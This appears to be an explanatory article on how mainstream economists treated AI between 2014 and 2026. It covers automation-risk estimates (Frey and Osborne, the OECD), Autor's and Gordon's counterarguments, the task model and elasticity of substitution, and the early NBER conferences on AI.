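# How mainstream economics has treated AI, from 2014 to 2026

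## Which ideas did economists bring to AI?

The economics of artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how machines that perform mental work change production, jobs, wages and growth. A public debate about automation and employment took shape around 2014, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers warned in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Between 2014 and 2026, economists described AI first as a threat to routine jobs, then as a way to make prediction cheaper, then as a broadly useful technology with modest gains. A growing minority came to describe it as a possible replacement for human thought.

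Mainstream economics means work by economists at major universities, the NBER, central banks and official bodies, including their widely read books. Their views of AI appear in those books and in working papers, surveys and official reports. The NBER, a private American nonprofit founded in 1920, links more than 1,900 academic economists and hosts many of the meetings where they decide what to study next. It circulates new findings before peer review in about 1,200 working papers a year, and its rules bar policy recommendations in them.

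Mainstream economics long left out speculation about machines that improve themselves. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, surveyed models of a technological "singularity" in 2013. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), mainstream economists had not begun to analyze the subject at that time, and most of the models Sandberg surveyed did not explain how AI would fit into standard economic theory.

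### Jobs, growth and general intelligence

Much of the literature is mainly about which jobs, wages and workers AI affects. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 how many American jobs computers might take, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee brought the subject to a wide audience in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). In 2016, economists wrote about it for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and for the White House. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) provided the most influential model in this work. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) how many work tasks language models could speed up. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) is a recent official report on the subject.

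Economists who frame AI in terms of growth mainly want to know how fast output and productivity will rise. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the best-known low estimate. Some books don't fit neatly into either framing. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb analyzed narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, as a fall in the price of prediction. The NBER volume they edited a year later, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, also dealt mostly with narrow systems.

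The AGI scenario differs from both because it starts from an assumption about the technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Trammell and Korinek use a slightly stricter definition, which requires AI to match skilled humans at all cognitive tasks. In 2018, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined how labor-replacing machines would affect the distribution of income, and in 2024 Korinek and Donghyun Suh compared paths to AGI. The organizers of a September 2025 conference asked every author to assume extremely capable AI and work out the consequences, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's introduction to the resulting NBER volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

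Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal 2025) defines it, in Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, as AI that would raise productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative once it lets capital stand in for labor closely enough to drive growth on its own. Because the growth threshold measures effects rather than abilities, an AI might match people at every mental task and still miss it for years, if firms adopted the AI slowly or physical work held output back. A system with serious gaps in its abilities might still cross the threshold.

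| Year | Work | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Brynjolfsson and McAfee, *The Second Machine Age* | Digital machines that raise output and spread the gains unevenly |
| 2016 | OECD, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* | Jobs at risk, with a count based on tasks |
| 2016 | White House, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* | Effects on workers and the policy response |
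| 2018 | Korinek and Stiglitz, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* | Who gains and who loses when machines replace labor |
| 2018 | Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, *Prediction Machines* | Cheap prediction |
| 2019 | Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (editors), *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* | First NBER volume on the subject, mostly about narrow AI |
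| 2019 | Acemoglu and Restrepo, *Automation and New Tasks* | Tasks that labor loses and gains |
| 2023 | Eloundou and colleagues, *GPTs are GPTs* | Exposure of occupations to language models |
| 2023 | Trammell and Korinek, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* | Growth and wages under full automation |
| 2024 | Korinek and Suh, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* | Output and wages on several paths to AGI |
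| 2024 | Acemoglu, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* | Modest productivity gains over ten years |
| 2025 | National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* | Productivity, jobs and skills |
| 2025 | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* | Nine "Grand Challenges" for research |
| 2025 | Agrawal and colleagues (editors), *The Economics of Transformative AI* | Sixteen conference studies of very capable AI |
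| 2026 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now* | Call to prepare, with sixteen Nobel laureates among the signers |

### Productivity, the labor share and general-purpose technologies

Economists judge a technology largely by its effect on total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth is the part of output growth that added labor and capital don't explain. The usual starting point is Robert Solow's production function, Y = A × F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the level of TFP. Because nobody can observe A directly, statisticians estimate its growth by subtracting the growth of capital and labor, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms among the sources of TFP growth, so TFP covers more than invention.

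Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, also rises when workers get more equipment. If firms buy many servers and output grows only in line with that spending, labor productivity rises but TFP doesn't change. Forecasts of AI's effect can therefore look further apart than they are when one author reports TFP and another reports output per hour or total GDP.

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The wage equals the labor share times output per worker, so wages can rise even as the share falls if output per worker grows fast enough. For most of the twentieth century, economists had little reason to study a falling share. Nicholas Kaldor observed in 1957 that growth in output per person and the labor share both stay roughly constant over long periods, and theorists built their growth models to reproduce those two facts. They therefore started with a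 strong presumption against both explosive growth and the disappearance of labor income.

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) defines a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes research in those industries more productive. Its examples include the steam engine and the electric motor. Much of the theory depends on the third property, because the gains come largely from what users invent around the technology, which takes time. Economists who place AI in this class therefore tend to expect large benefits that arrive slowly. The comparison also assumes that production will still depend on people, as it did after steam and electricity changed what they did at work.

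### The task model

In *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2010), Acemoglu and Autor proposed a model in which machines can take over particular tasks from workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo later based their account of automation on the same idea.

Suppose that producing the economy's output takes a range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. Order them so that people's advantage over machines grows with the number: low-numbered tasks suit machines and high-numbered ones suit people. There is a threshold, T. Capital does every task below T and labor does every task above it. Suppose also that the economy spends the same amount on each task, whatever the task costs. Capital then earns a share T of income, and labor earns the rest:

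labor share = 1 − T, and so w = (1 − T) × Y/L.

Now an invention lets machines do the next few tasks, and the threshold rises by a small amount ΔT. Firms adopt the machines only if they are cheaper than the workers they replace. Let S be the proportional cost saving on those tasks, or more exactly the logarithm of the worker's cost divided by the machine's. Output rises by about S × ΔT. The labor share falls by ΔT, since people now do fewer tasks. The wage feels both forces:

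proportional change in the wage = S × ΔT − ΔT/(1 − T).

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the subtracted term displacement. Workers who lose their tasks crowd into those that remain, which lowers pay. The term with S is the productivity gain, which makes the economy richer and raises demand for the remaining human tasks. Wages rise if the saving is large and fall if it is small. An invention that is only slightly cheaper than the worker is thus the worst kind for labor, because it displaces workers and adds almost nothing to output. This worry is less familiar than the one about highly capable machines, and it shaped much of Acemoglu's later writing on AI.

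That calculation holds the stock of capital fixed. Automation usually raises the return on capital, which attracts investment, and the new equipment makes workers in the remaining tasks more productive. If investment continues until the return falls to its original level, the wage in the model rises by S × ΔT/(1 − T), which is always positive. The effect on wages therefore depends largely on how long the adjustment takes and whether the return does fall back. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which better robots keep the return high and draw capital away from the equipment that workers use, so wages can fall permanently.

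Labor also gains tasks. Software testing and the maintenance of industrial robots were not jobs in 1900. In the model, new tasks enter at the top of the range, where people have the greatest advantage, and the oldest tasks drop out at the bottom. If N marks the top of the range, the labor share becomes N − T. Automation lowers the share by raising T, but new tasks restore it by raising N, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. Using data on American industries, they attributed slower employment growth over three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. Economists later found further evidence in the spread of industrial robots.

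Better tools can help workers without moving the threshold. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) distinguishes technology that makes labor or capital better at the tasks each already does from automation and from the creation of new tasks. In the simple version above, a tool that makes people more productive at their own tasks raises wages and leaves the labor share unchanged. Much of the debate over language models has been about which of these kinds of technology they are.

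In the model, the threshold T can reach N, at which point people have no tasks left and the labor share is zero. Before 2022, few economists studied this case. Most applied work was about a threshold that rises slowly while new tasks appear at about the same pace.

### The elasticity of substitution

Equal spending on every task is a convenient assumption and a strong one. To relax it, economists use the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily one input or good replaces another. Formally, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. A constant-elasticity production function, usually "CES" for short, keeps that number the same at every level of output. Trammell and Korinek write it as

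Y = (a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

Here A and B stand for the productivity of capital and of labor separately, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. If each input earns what it adds to output at the margin, their incomes stand in the ratio

labor share / capital share = ((1 − a)/a) × (BL/AK)^ρ.

Suppose machines accumulate while the number of workers and their productivity stay the same. When the elasticity is below one (ρ is negative), output rises toward a ceiling that depends only on labor. The labor share rises toward one, because each new machine is worth less without more people to work with it. When the elasticity is above one (ρ is positive), output never falls below a fixed multiple of AK. An economy that keeps saving can then keep growing by using machines to build more machines, provided they are productive enough to outpace depreciation, and the labor share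 falls toward zero. When the elasticity is exactly one, the formula reduces to the Cobb–Douglas function, in which the shares stay constant however much capital there is.

Wages can rise even as labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. In this function the wage is proportional to output per worker raised to the power 1 − ρ, so it rises with output per worker unless ρ equals one, meaning machines are perfect substitutes for people.

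Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at no more than one. This agrees with the history in Korinek's 2024 research summary, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which has the same title as the later volume. Land was the scarce input before industrialization. As machines multiplied, labor became scarce instead, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. Much of the debate over AGI is about whether the elasticity will rise above one. Economists also apply the same formula to tasks instead of inputs. If tasks substitute poorly for one another, spending shifts toward those machines cannot do, and a few such "weak links" can hold back the whole economy however good the machines become.

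### What economists believed in 2013

Economists who met the new AI in 2014 already had a theory of computers. Part of it was the idea of a race between technology and education, which Jan Tinbergen set out in 1974 and which Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, call "a mainstay of labor economics." In the standard version there are two kinds of worker, skilled and unskilled, and technology favors the skilled. With σ as the elasticity of substitution between them,

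growth of the skill premium = ((σ − 1)/σ) × growth of skilled workers' relative productivity − (1/σ) × growth of their relative numbers.

Economists usually put σ above one, so technology pushes the premium up and more schooling pushes it down. The policy lesson was more education.

Acemoglu and Autor had already catalogued what this model could not explain. Real wages of low-skilled men had dropped, and jobs had grown at the top and the bottom of the skill range relative to the middle. A better account came from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, who started from what computers do. They called a task routine if a machine could accomplish it by following explicit rules. In their model computers replace people perfectly in routine tasks and make people more valuable in the rest:

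Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β,

where C is computer capital, L_R and L_N are routine and nonroutine labor, and β lies between 0 and 1. As computers get cheaper, the pay for routine work falls with their price. Some workers move to nonroutine tasks, where the abundance of cheap calculation has raised the value of judgment and communication. Educated workers have the advantage there, so demand for them rises.

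The three tested this against descriptions of American occupations from 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s onward, and it fell most in the industries that computerized fastest. In the 1960s, there was almost no such relationship. The decline appeared at every level of education, so rising college attendance could not fully explain it. Shifts in tasks could account for 60 percent of the estimated rise in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

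The theory fitted the computers of its time well. It limited machines to tasks whose rules people could spell out, because programmers had to write those rules into the software. Autor and colleagues quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell," and listed driving through city traffic and reading messy handwriting on a check among the tasks that computers could not yet do. In a footnote, they described neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, as a technology under development that had played little part in the computer revolution.

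## Why did the debate of 2014 to 2016 center on jobs?

In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who had helped write the 2003 theory of routine tasks, doubted that anyone could find the rules behind a left turn against oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) cited both to show how quickly the range of tasks computers could do had grown. Economists had listed truck driving among the jobs that computers would barely affect, and now engineers were testing self-driving cars on public roads.

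Self-driving cars appeared while the American labor market was weak. Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, and employment did not return to its pre-recession level until 2014, though output had recovered by about 2011. Economists also had older worries about job polarization, the shift of employment away from middle-paid clerical and factory work. The labor share, which Kaldor had described as constant, was falling too. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated in 2013 that it had dropped by about five percentage points worldwide since the early 1980s, and they attributed roughly half of the drop to cheaper investment goods, especially computers.

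Each of these facts has explanations other than automation. Weak spending after a financial crisis slows hiring, and offshoring removes some of the same middle-paid jobs that software does. But automation offered a single explanation for all of them, and in a McKinsey survey that Frey and Osborne cite, 44 percent of the firms that had cut staff since 2008 said they had done so through automation.

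### Bounty and spread

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at MIT, popularized the story in *The Second Machine Age*, published in January 2014. They argued that computers were doing for mental power what the steam engine had done for muscle. To explain why the results seemed to arrive so suddenly, they used the legend of the inventor who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and double the amount on each square after that. The numbers stay manageable for the first half of the board and then become enormous. Assuming that computing power had doubled every eighteen months since 1958, they calculated that the world entered the second half of the board in 2006.

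Brynjolfsson and McAfee called the gain from technology "bounty", meaning more goods, in more variety and of better quality, at lower cost. They thought GDP understated it because statisticians count free services, such as online encyclopedias and maps, at little or nothing. They called the widening gap between people in income, wealth and prospects "spread". Median household income in the United States fell by nearly a tenth between 1999 and 2011, even as GDP reached a record. They blamed technology for much of this because it favored skilled workers over unskilled ones and owners of capital over workers, and let the best performer in a field serve the whole market with digital copies. They recommended better schools, more entrepreneurship and more immigration of skilled people. For the longer run, they recommended a negative income tax, under which the government tops up the earnings of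 low-paid workers.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee did consider machines that match people at everything, in a thought experiment about cheap androids that could do any human job, including building more androids. Output would soar, the owners of androids, land and other capital would collect all the income, and people with only their labor to sell would earn nothing. In a variant, the androids could do everything except cook, and so many people would compete for cooking jobs that cooks would earn very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concluded that no economic law guarantees work for everyone as technology advances, and then returned to the labor market of 2014. Near the end of the book they discussed self-aware machines and the technological singularity, which they would not rule out but thought a long way off. They gave no date or probability for the androids and did not discuss the years before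 such machines might arrive. Their practical advice assumed that people would keep an advantage in new ideas, in recognizing broad patterns and in complicated communication.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, gave the public debate the number it had lacked. They started with O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks in each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. After merging categories, they had 702 occupations covering about 97 percent of American employment.

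They then labeled 70 of these occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. For each, they asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the job's tasks, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 if the group judged all its tasks automatable, allowing for some simplification of the work, and a 0 otherwise. The group gave 37 of the 70 a 1.

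To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed a theory of what holds machines back. They named three engineering "bottlenecks" and picked nine O\*NET ratings to measure them:

- perception and manipulation, measured by finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces;
- creative intelligence, measured by originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
- social intelligence, measured by social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

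A statistical program called a classifier learned how the nine ratings relate to the labels. It gives each occupation a hidden score, f, and turns the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

A score of zero means even odds. The classifier was a Gaussian process, a model in which occupations with similar ratings get similar scores, but the relation doesn't have to be a straight line. Frey and Osborne tested it a hundred times, each time fitting it to a random half of the 70 labels and predicting the rest. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.894, against 0.827 for a linear version. The predictions agreed well with the opinions of the people in the workshop, but the test could not show whether those opinions were right about the technology.

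Frey and Osborne treated the workshop's labels as noisy measurements, so the classifier's estimates could differ from them. Workshop participants had labeled waiters safe from automation, but the classifier gave waiters a 0.94 probability of being automated. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) cited the waiterless restaurant chain Eatsa, which closed its last restaurants in 2019, as proof that the algorithm had been right.

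Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was at least 0.7, and they counted everyone who worked in it. Based on 2010 employment, that came to 47 percent of American jobs, or roughly 65 million. Another 19 percent were at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. They wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and the creation of new jobs, and they did not estimate how many jobs would be lost.

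Most people who repeated the number left those limits out. Other researchers applied the same probabilities to the mix of occupations elsewhere and got about 35 percent for Finland, 59 percent for Germany, and 45 to more than 60 percent across Europe. *The future of employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2017) appeared in a journal after the 2013 version had already influenced the debate for more than three years.

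### Nine percent from the same labels

The best-known correction to Frey and Osborne's estimates was a paper commissioned by the OECD, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. In it, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued that machines take over tasks but rarely whole occupations, and that two people with the same job title may do quite different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of automation, yet only 24 percent of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople a 92 percent chance, yet only 4 percent did their jobs with neither.

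The OECD estimate was a second round of prediction, though people often describe it as a count of tasks. Arntz and colleagues used PIAAC, an international survey in which workers report what they do on the job. They attached Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation to the American respondents and estimated how these varied with the workers' answers and with education, income, sex, industry and firm size. The survey gave only broad occupational groups, so each worker matched several of the 702 occupations. The researchers kept all the matches, gave more weight to those that best fitted the worker's answers, and re-estimated until the weights settled. They then used the final equation to assign a probability to each worker in the United States and 20 other countries. Nine percent of American workers had a probability of 70 percent or more. The average share across the 21 countries was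 also 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria.

The same job can fall on either side of the high-risk threshold, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100,000 people work as claims clerks in insurance offices. In O\*NET the average clerk rates low on originality, negotiation and caring for others, so the job resembles office work that the Oxford group labeled automatable, and the classifier gives it a hidden score of f = 2. The probability of automation is then 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. Because this exceeds 0.7, Frey and Osborne's method puts all 100,000 clerks at high risk.

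Now suppose that a survey asks the clerks themselves. A fifth of them process forms alone, half work in teams, and the remaining 30 percent work in teams and also spend hours calming and persuading customers. Let the OECD-style equation start from a score of 1.4, subtract 0.7 for teamwork, and subtract another 0.8 for persuasion:

| Claims clerks | Share | Score | Probability | Counted as high-risk? |
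|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone on forms | 20% | 1.4 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Work in teams | 50% | 0.7 | 0.67 | No |
| Work in teams and persuade customers | 30% | −0.1 | 0.48 | No |

Now 20,000 clerks count as "high risk", four-fifths fewer than before, although the clerks' average probability of automation has fallen only from 0.88 to 0.64. The count fell more sharply because half of the clerks are just under the cut-off. Something similar happened with the real data. Frey and Osborne's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, and the OECD equation moved them toward the middle, where few workers exceed 70 percent.

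The main dispute is how much of the pull reflects real differences between workers. Frey and Osborne thought that very little of it did. They argued that truck drivers do much the same work everywhere, and that where tasks do vary, firms simplify them to suit the machine, as farms did when tractors arrived. They also objected to using personal traits as inputs, because a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi would be rated safer from automation than a man who had driven one for decades. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, had little confidence in the 47 percent estimate but agreed that variation within occupations did not explain most of the gap. They attributed the gap to the survey's 39 broad occupational groups, which combine jobs that Frey and Osborne had treated separately. A later OECD study left out the demographic variables and put 14 percent of jobs at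 high risk of automation, with another 32 percent at a risk between 50 and 70 percent.

Coelli and Borland also found problems in the 70 labels. The workshop had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their O\*NET description includes giving advice and interpreting a client's records. The share of jobs at high risk also depended heavily on the cut-off. It would have been 64 percent at a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 percent at 0.9. Coelli and Borland then compared the predictions with employment from 2013 to 2018, and found that the "high-risk" occupations had grown by about 7 percent, against 11 percent for the rest. The number of personal care aides, whom the classifier had placed at high risk, nearly doubled. Once Coelli and Borland took account of whether a job was routine, as economists had done since 2003, Frey and Osborne's probabilities did not improve the forecast.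 Five years is a short test of a claim about a decade or two, and Frey and Osborne had not promised to forecast employment. But the test suggests that their probabilities predicted near-term employment no better than the older theory they had called inadequate.

The estimates of 47, 14 and 9 percent all depend on the same 70 judgments from one workshop in Oxford. The White House reported the range from 9 to 47 percent in 2016, and many readers thought it showed how much independent experts disagreed.

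### Autor's reply

David Autor, the MIT economist who developed the 2003 theory with Levy and Murnane, answered the new alarm about jobs in two papers. He presented *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* to central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2014 and published *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* a year later. He made two independent arguments.

Part of the debate concerned what machines can do. Autor named his paradox after a remark by Polanyi that he had quoted in 2003. He thought programmers still could not automate tasks such as judging a face or a persuasive paragraph, because people follow rules for these tasks that they cannot state. He saw two ways around this. Engineers can simplify the surroundings, as Amazon did by fitting its warehouses for robots. He put Google's car in this group because it relied on detailed maps that people had prepared in advance, and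 so was less adaptable than it looked. Engineers can also use machine learning, in which the machine infers the rules from examples. Autor reported that some researchers expected this to match human ability as data and computing power grew, while others thought it would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. He leaned toward the doubters. He noted that a program can learn from thousands of pictures what chairs usually look like, but a person also knows that a chair is for sitting on, and can judge an odd object by that purpose.

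His other argument was about demand, and it holds even if machines improve. Most work needs several inputs together, so improving one makes the others more valuable. Suppose a product succeeds only if a machine step and a human step both go right, with probabilities m and h. The success rate is m × h. Raising h by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the success rate when m is 0.5 and 0.09 when m is 0.9, so the better machine makes the worker's care almost twice as valuable.

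Autor argued that workers gain from automation if they do the tasks that remain, if newcomers can't easily enter the job, and if customers buy more as the price falls. His favorite example was the bank teller, drawn from research by the economist James Bessen. American banks installed about 300,000 cash machines between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of tellers rose slightly, from roughly 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers and was therefore cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the remaining tellers spent more of their time selling the bank's services. The example has become less convincing because teller employment fell steeply after 2010, as customers moved to banking on their phones and had less need for branches.

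Both sides expected polarization to end. Frey and Osborne thought machines would move on from middle-paid jobs to low-paid ones. Autor expected middle-paid work to recover, since many jobs in health care and the skilled trades combine routine technical tasks with judgment and personal contact in ways that are hard to separate. He thought the prospect of machines making human labor unnecessary was remote, but wrote that if it happened, the chief economic problem would be distribution, because there would be great wealth and a hard question about who owned it.

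Arntz and colleagues also cited an estimate that computerization created a net 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010, because cheaper production raised demand enough to more than offset the labor saved. They stressed that firms adopt new technology slowly. In a German survey, only 18 percent of firms had heard of "Industrie 4.0," the government's plan for digital factories, and 4 percent had started on it or were about to.

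Autor's view was close to the mainstream among economists. In February 2014 the University of Chicago's IGM Forum polled its panel of prominent economists about robots. A large majority agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. The panel split on whether information technology and automation were a central reason median wages had stagnated for a decade. On that statement, 43 percent agreed, 28 percent disagreed or strongly disagreed, and most of the others were uncertain. Both statements were about the past, so the poll did not measure opinion on what more capable machines might do.

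### Gordon's case for slow growth

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University worried instead that new technology would do too little. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, a 2012 NBER paper, he divided modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first brought steam and railroads. The second, which began in the late nineteenth century, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and indoor plumbing. Its effects continued until about 1970. The third brought computers and the internet. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 2.3 percent a year from 1891 to 1972 and by 1.4 percent from 1972 to 1996. Growth rose to about 2.5 percent from 1996 to 2004, which Gordon credited to computers and the internet, then fell to 1.3 percent.

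Robert Gordon thought the great inventions of the nineteenth century could happen only once. To illustrate this, he asked readers to choose between two options. They could keep running water, indoor toilets and every device invented up to 2002. Or they could have everything invented since, including Facebook and the iPad, but give up indoor toilets and carry their water in from outside. He expected few people to choose the second option.

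Gordon then listed six "headwinds" that would slow growth regardless of new inventions: an aging population, stalled progress in education, rising inequality, competition from abroad, the cost of energy and environmental protection, and public and private debt. After subtracting their effects, he calculated that consumption per person for the bottom 99 percent of Americans might grow by less than half a percent a year for decades. His book-length history, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), put TFP growth at 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.4 percent from 2004 to 2014, and projected growth in output per person of 0.8 percent a year through 2040. It also examined robots, driverless cars and AI, which Gordon expected to keep improving at the gradual pace of earlier decades.

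Brynjolfsson and Gordon debated at the TED conference in 2013, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee replied to Gordon in *The Second Machine Age*. They argued that inventors combine existing ideas, so the stock of possible combinations grows instead of running out. They also argued that productivity had lagged in the same way for decades after factories got electric motors, until managers redesigned the work. The evidence then available favored Gordon. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should have jumped, but it was growing more slowly than at almost any time since the 1890s. However, Gordon made his forecast by extending the recent past and subtracting the headwinds, so his method could not predict the effect of a technology that broke with the past.

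### What the phase missed

Frey and Osborne found that both pay and education fell steeply as the probability of automation rose. Arntz and colleagues, who disputed almost everything else, found the same pattern in all 21 countries. The advice followed easily: workers should move toward creative and social skills. These are some of Frey and Osborne's probabilities:

| Occupation | Probability of automation |
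|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.04 |
| Developers of application software | 0.04 |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 |
| Graphic designers | 0.08 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 |
| Drivers of heavy trucks | 0.79 |
| Construction laborers | 0.88 |
| Roofers | 0.90 |

Within ten years, economists who studied language models would rank writers, mathematicians and programmers among the most exposed workers and roofers among the least. Frey and Osborne did write that large databases of code might eventually let algorithms write programs to a human's specification, and do it better than human programmers. But they based their probabilities on the O\*NET ratings, which score software developers high on originality. Because originality was on their list of bottlenecks to automation, software developers received low probabilities. The estimates for manual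 work were too high. Frey and Osborne had also named dexterity as a bottleneck, yet Coelli and Borland found that occupations needing more of it received higher probabilities of automation, because the 70 labels used to train the classifier did not link handling objects to a lower risk.

The list of bottlenecks rested on an old assumption that people must be able to state a rule before a computer can follow it. Frey and Osborne thought creative work was safe from automation because nobody could state human values clearly enough to encode them in a program. They thought work requiring social intelligence was safe partly because chatbots kept failing to pass for human in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest, since they lacked common sense that people find hard to articulate. Autor's chair example rests on the same assumption. All three knew that machine learning had already solved this problem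 for handwriting and, in part, for driving, because a system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rule. They doubted that this would extend to language and judgment, which was reasonable given how poor chatbots were in 2014.

General intelligence got only a few lines in these papers. Frey and Osborne thought whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it as software, was unlikely within a decade or two, but they expected its effect on employment to be "vast" if it came. In a footnote they recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had promised in 1970 a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Arntz and colleagues cited William Nordhaus's finding that human labor was unlikely to become obsolete this century.

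## What did it mean to treat AI as cheap prediction?

Computers that learn from examples improved quickly after 2012, mainly through deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Researchers measured progress in image recognition on ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million labeled photographs. The best programs mislabeled over 30 percent of the pictures in 2010 and less than 5 percent in 2016, about the human error rate on the same test. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) cites such results alongside commercial developments. Facebook was making more than 4.5 billion translations a day with neural networks, and investors put over $5 billion into private AI companies in 2016, up from $589 million in 2012.

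Economists had done little research on these systems. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto invited 30 colleagues to the NBER's first conference on the economics of AI, in Toronto on September 13 and 14, 2017. In the invitation, they asked what would have happened to research on the internet if leading economists had met in 1995 to plan it. They wanted a research agenda for the next 20 years. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the university's Creative Destruction Lab, a program for start-ups, supported the meeting.

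The program of NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists 14 papers on subjects including privacy, trade and economic growth. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, all pioneers of deep learning, spoke at dinner. The economists included the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

The volume followed in 2019. In their *Introduction*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb sorted its 24 chapters into four themes: AI as a general-purpose technology; growth, jobs and inequality; regulation; and the effect of machine learning on economic research. They also noticed that contributors meant three things by AI. Most meant machine learning, as a tool for statistical prediction. Some meant automation in general, which they studied with data on factory robots. A few touched on general intelligence, which the editors thought worth exploring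 whether it arrived soon, in a millennium or never. No chapter was mainly about general intelligence, though Aghion, Jones and Jones considered self-improving AI in their chapter on growth, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman closed the volume by doubting that there was much computers would never be able to do.

The chapters on regulation give a good idea of the systems most contributors had in mind. They cover what firms may do with data about shoppers, who pays when an automated product injures someone, and whether owning a lot of data gives a company too much market power. The NBER repeated the conference each autumn. At the 2018 conference, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues presented work on the algorithms that make decisions in online marketplaces.

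### The price of a prediction

*Prediction Machines* (2018) grew out of the same project. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb began by asking, as economists often do, what a new technology makes cheap. Computers made arithmetic cheap, so people did more of it and also turned other problems into arithmetic. Photography, for instance, depended on chemistry until digital cameras replaced film with calculation.

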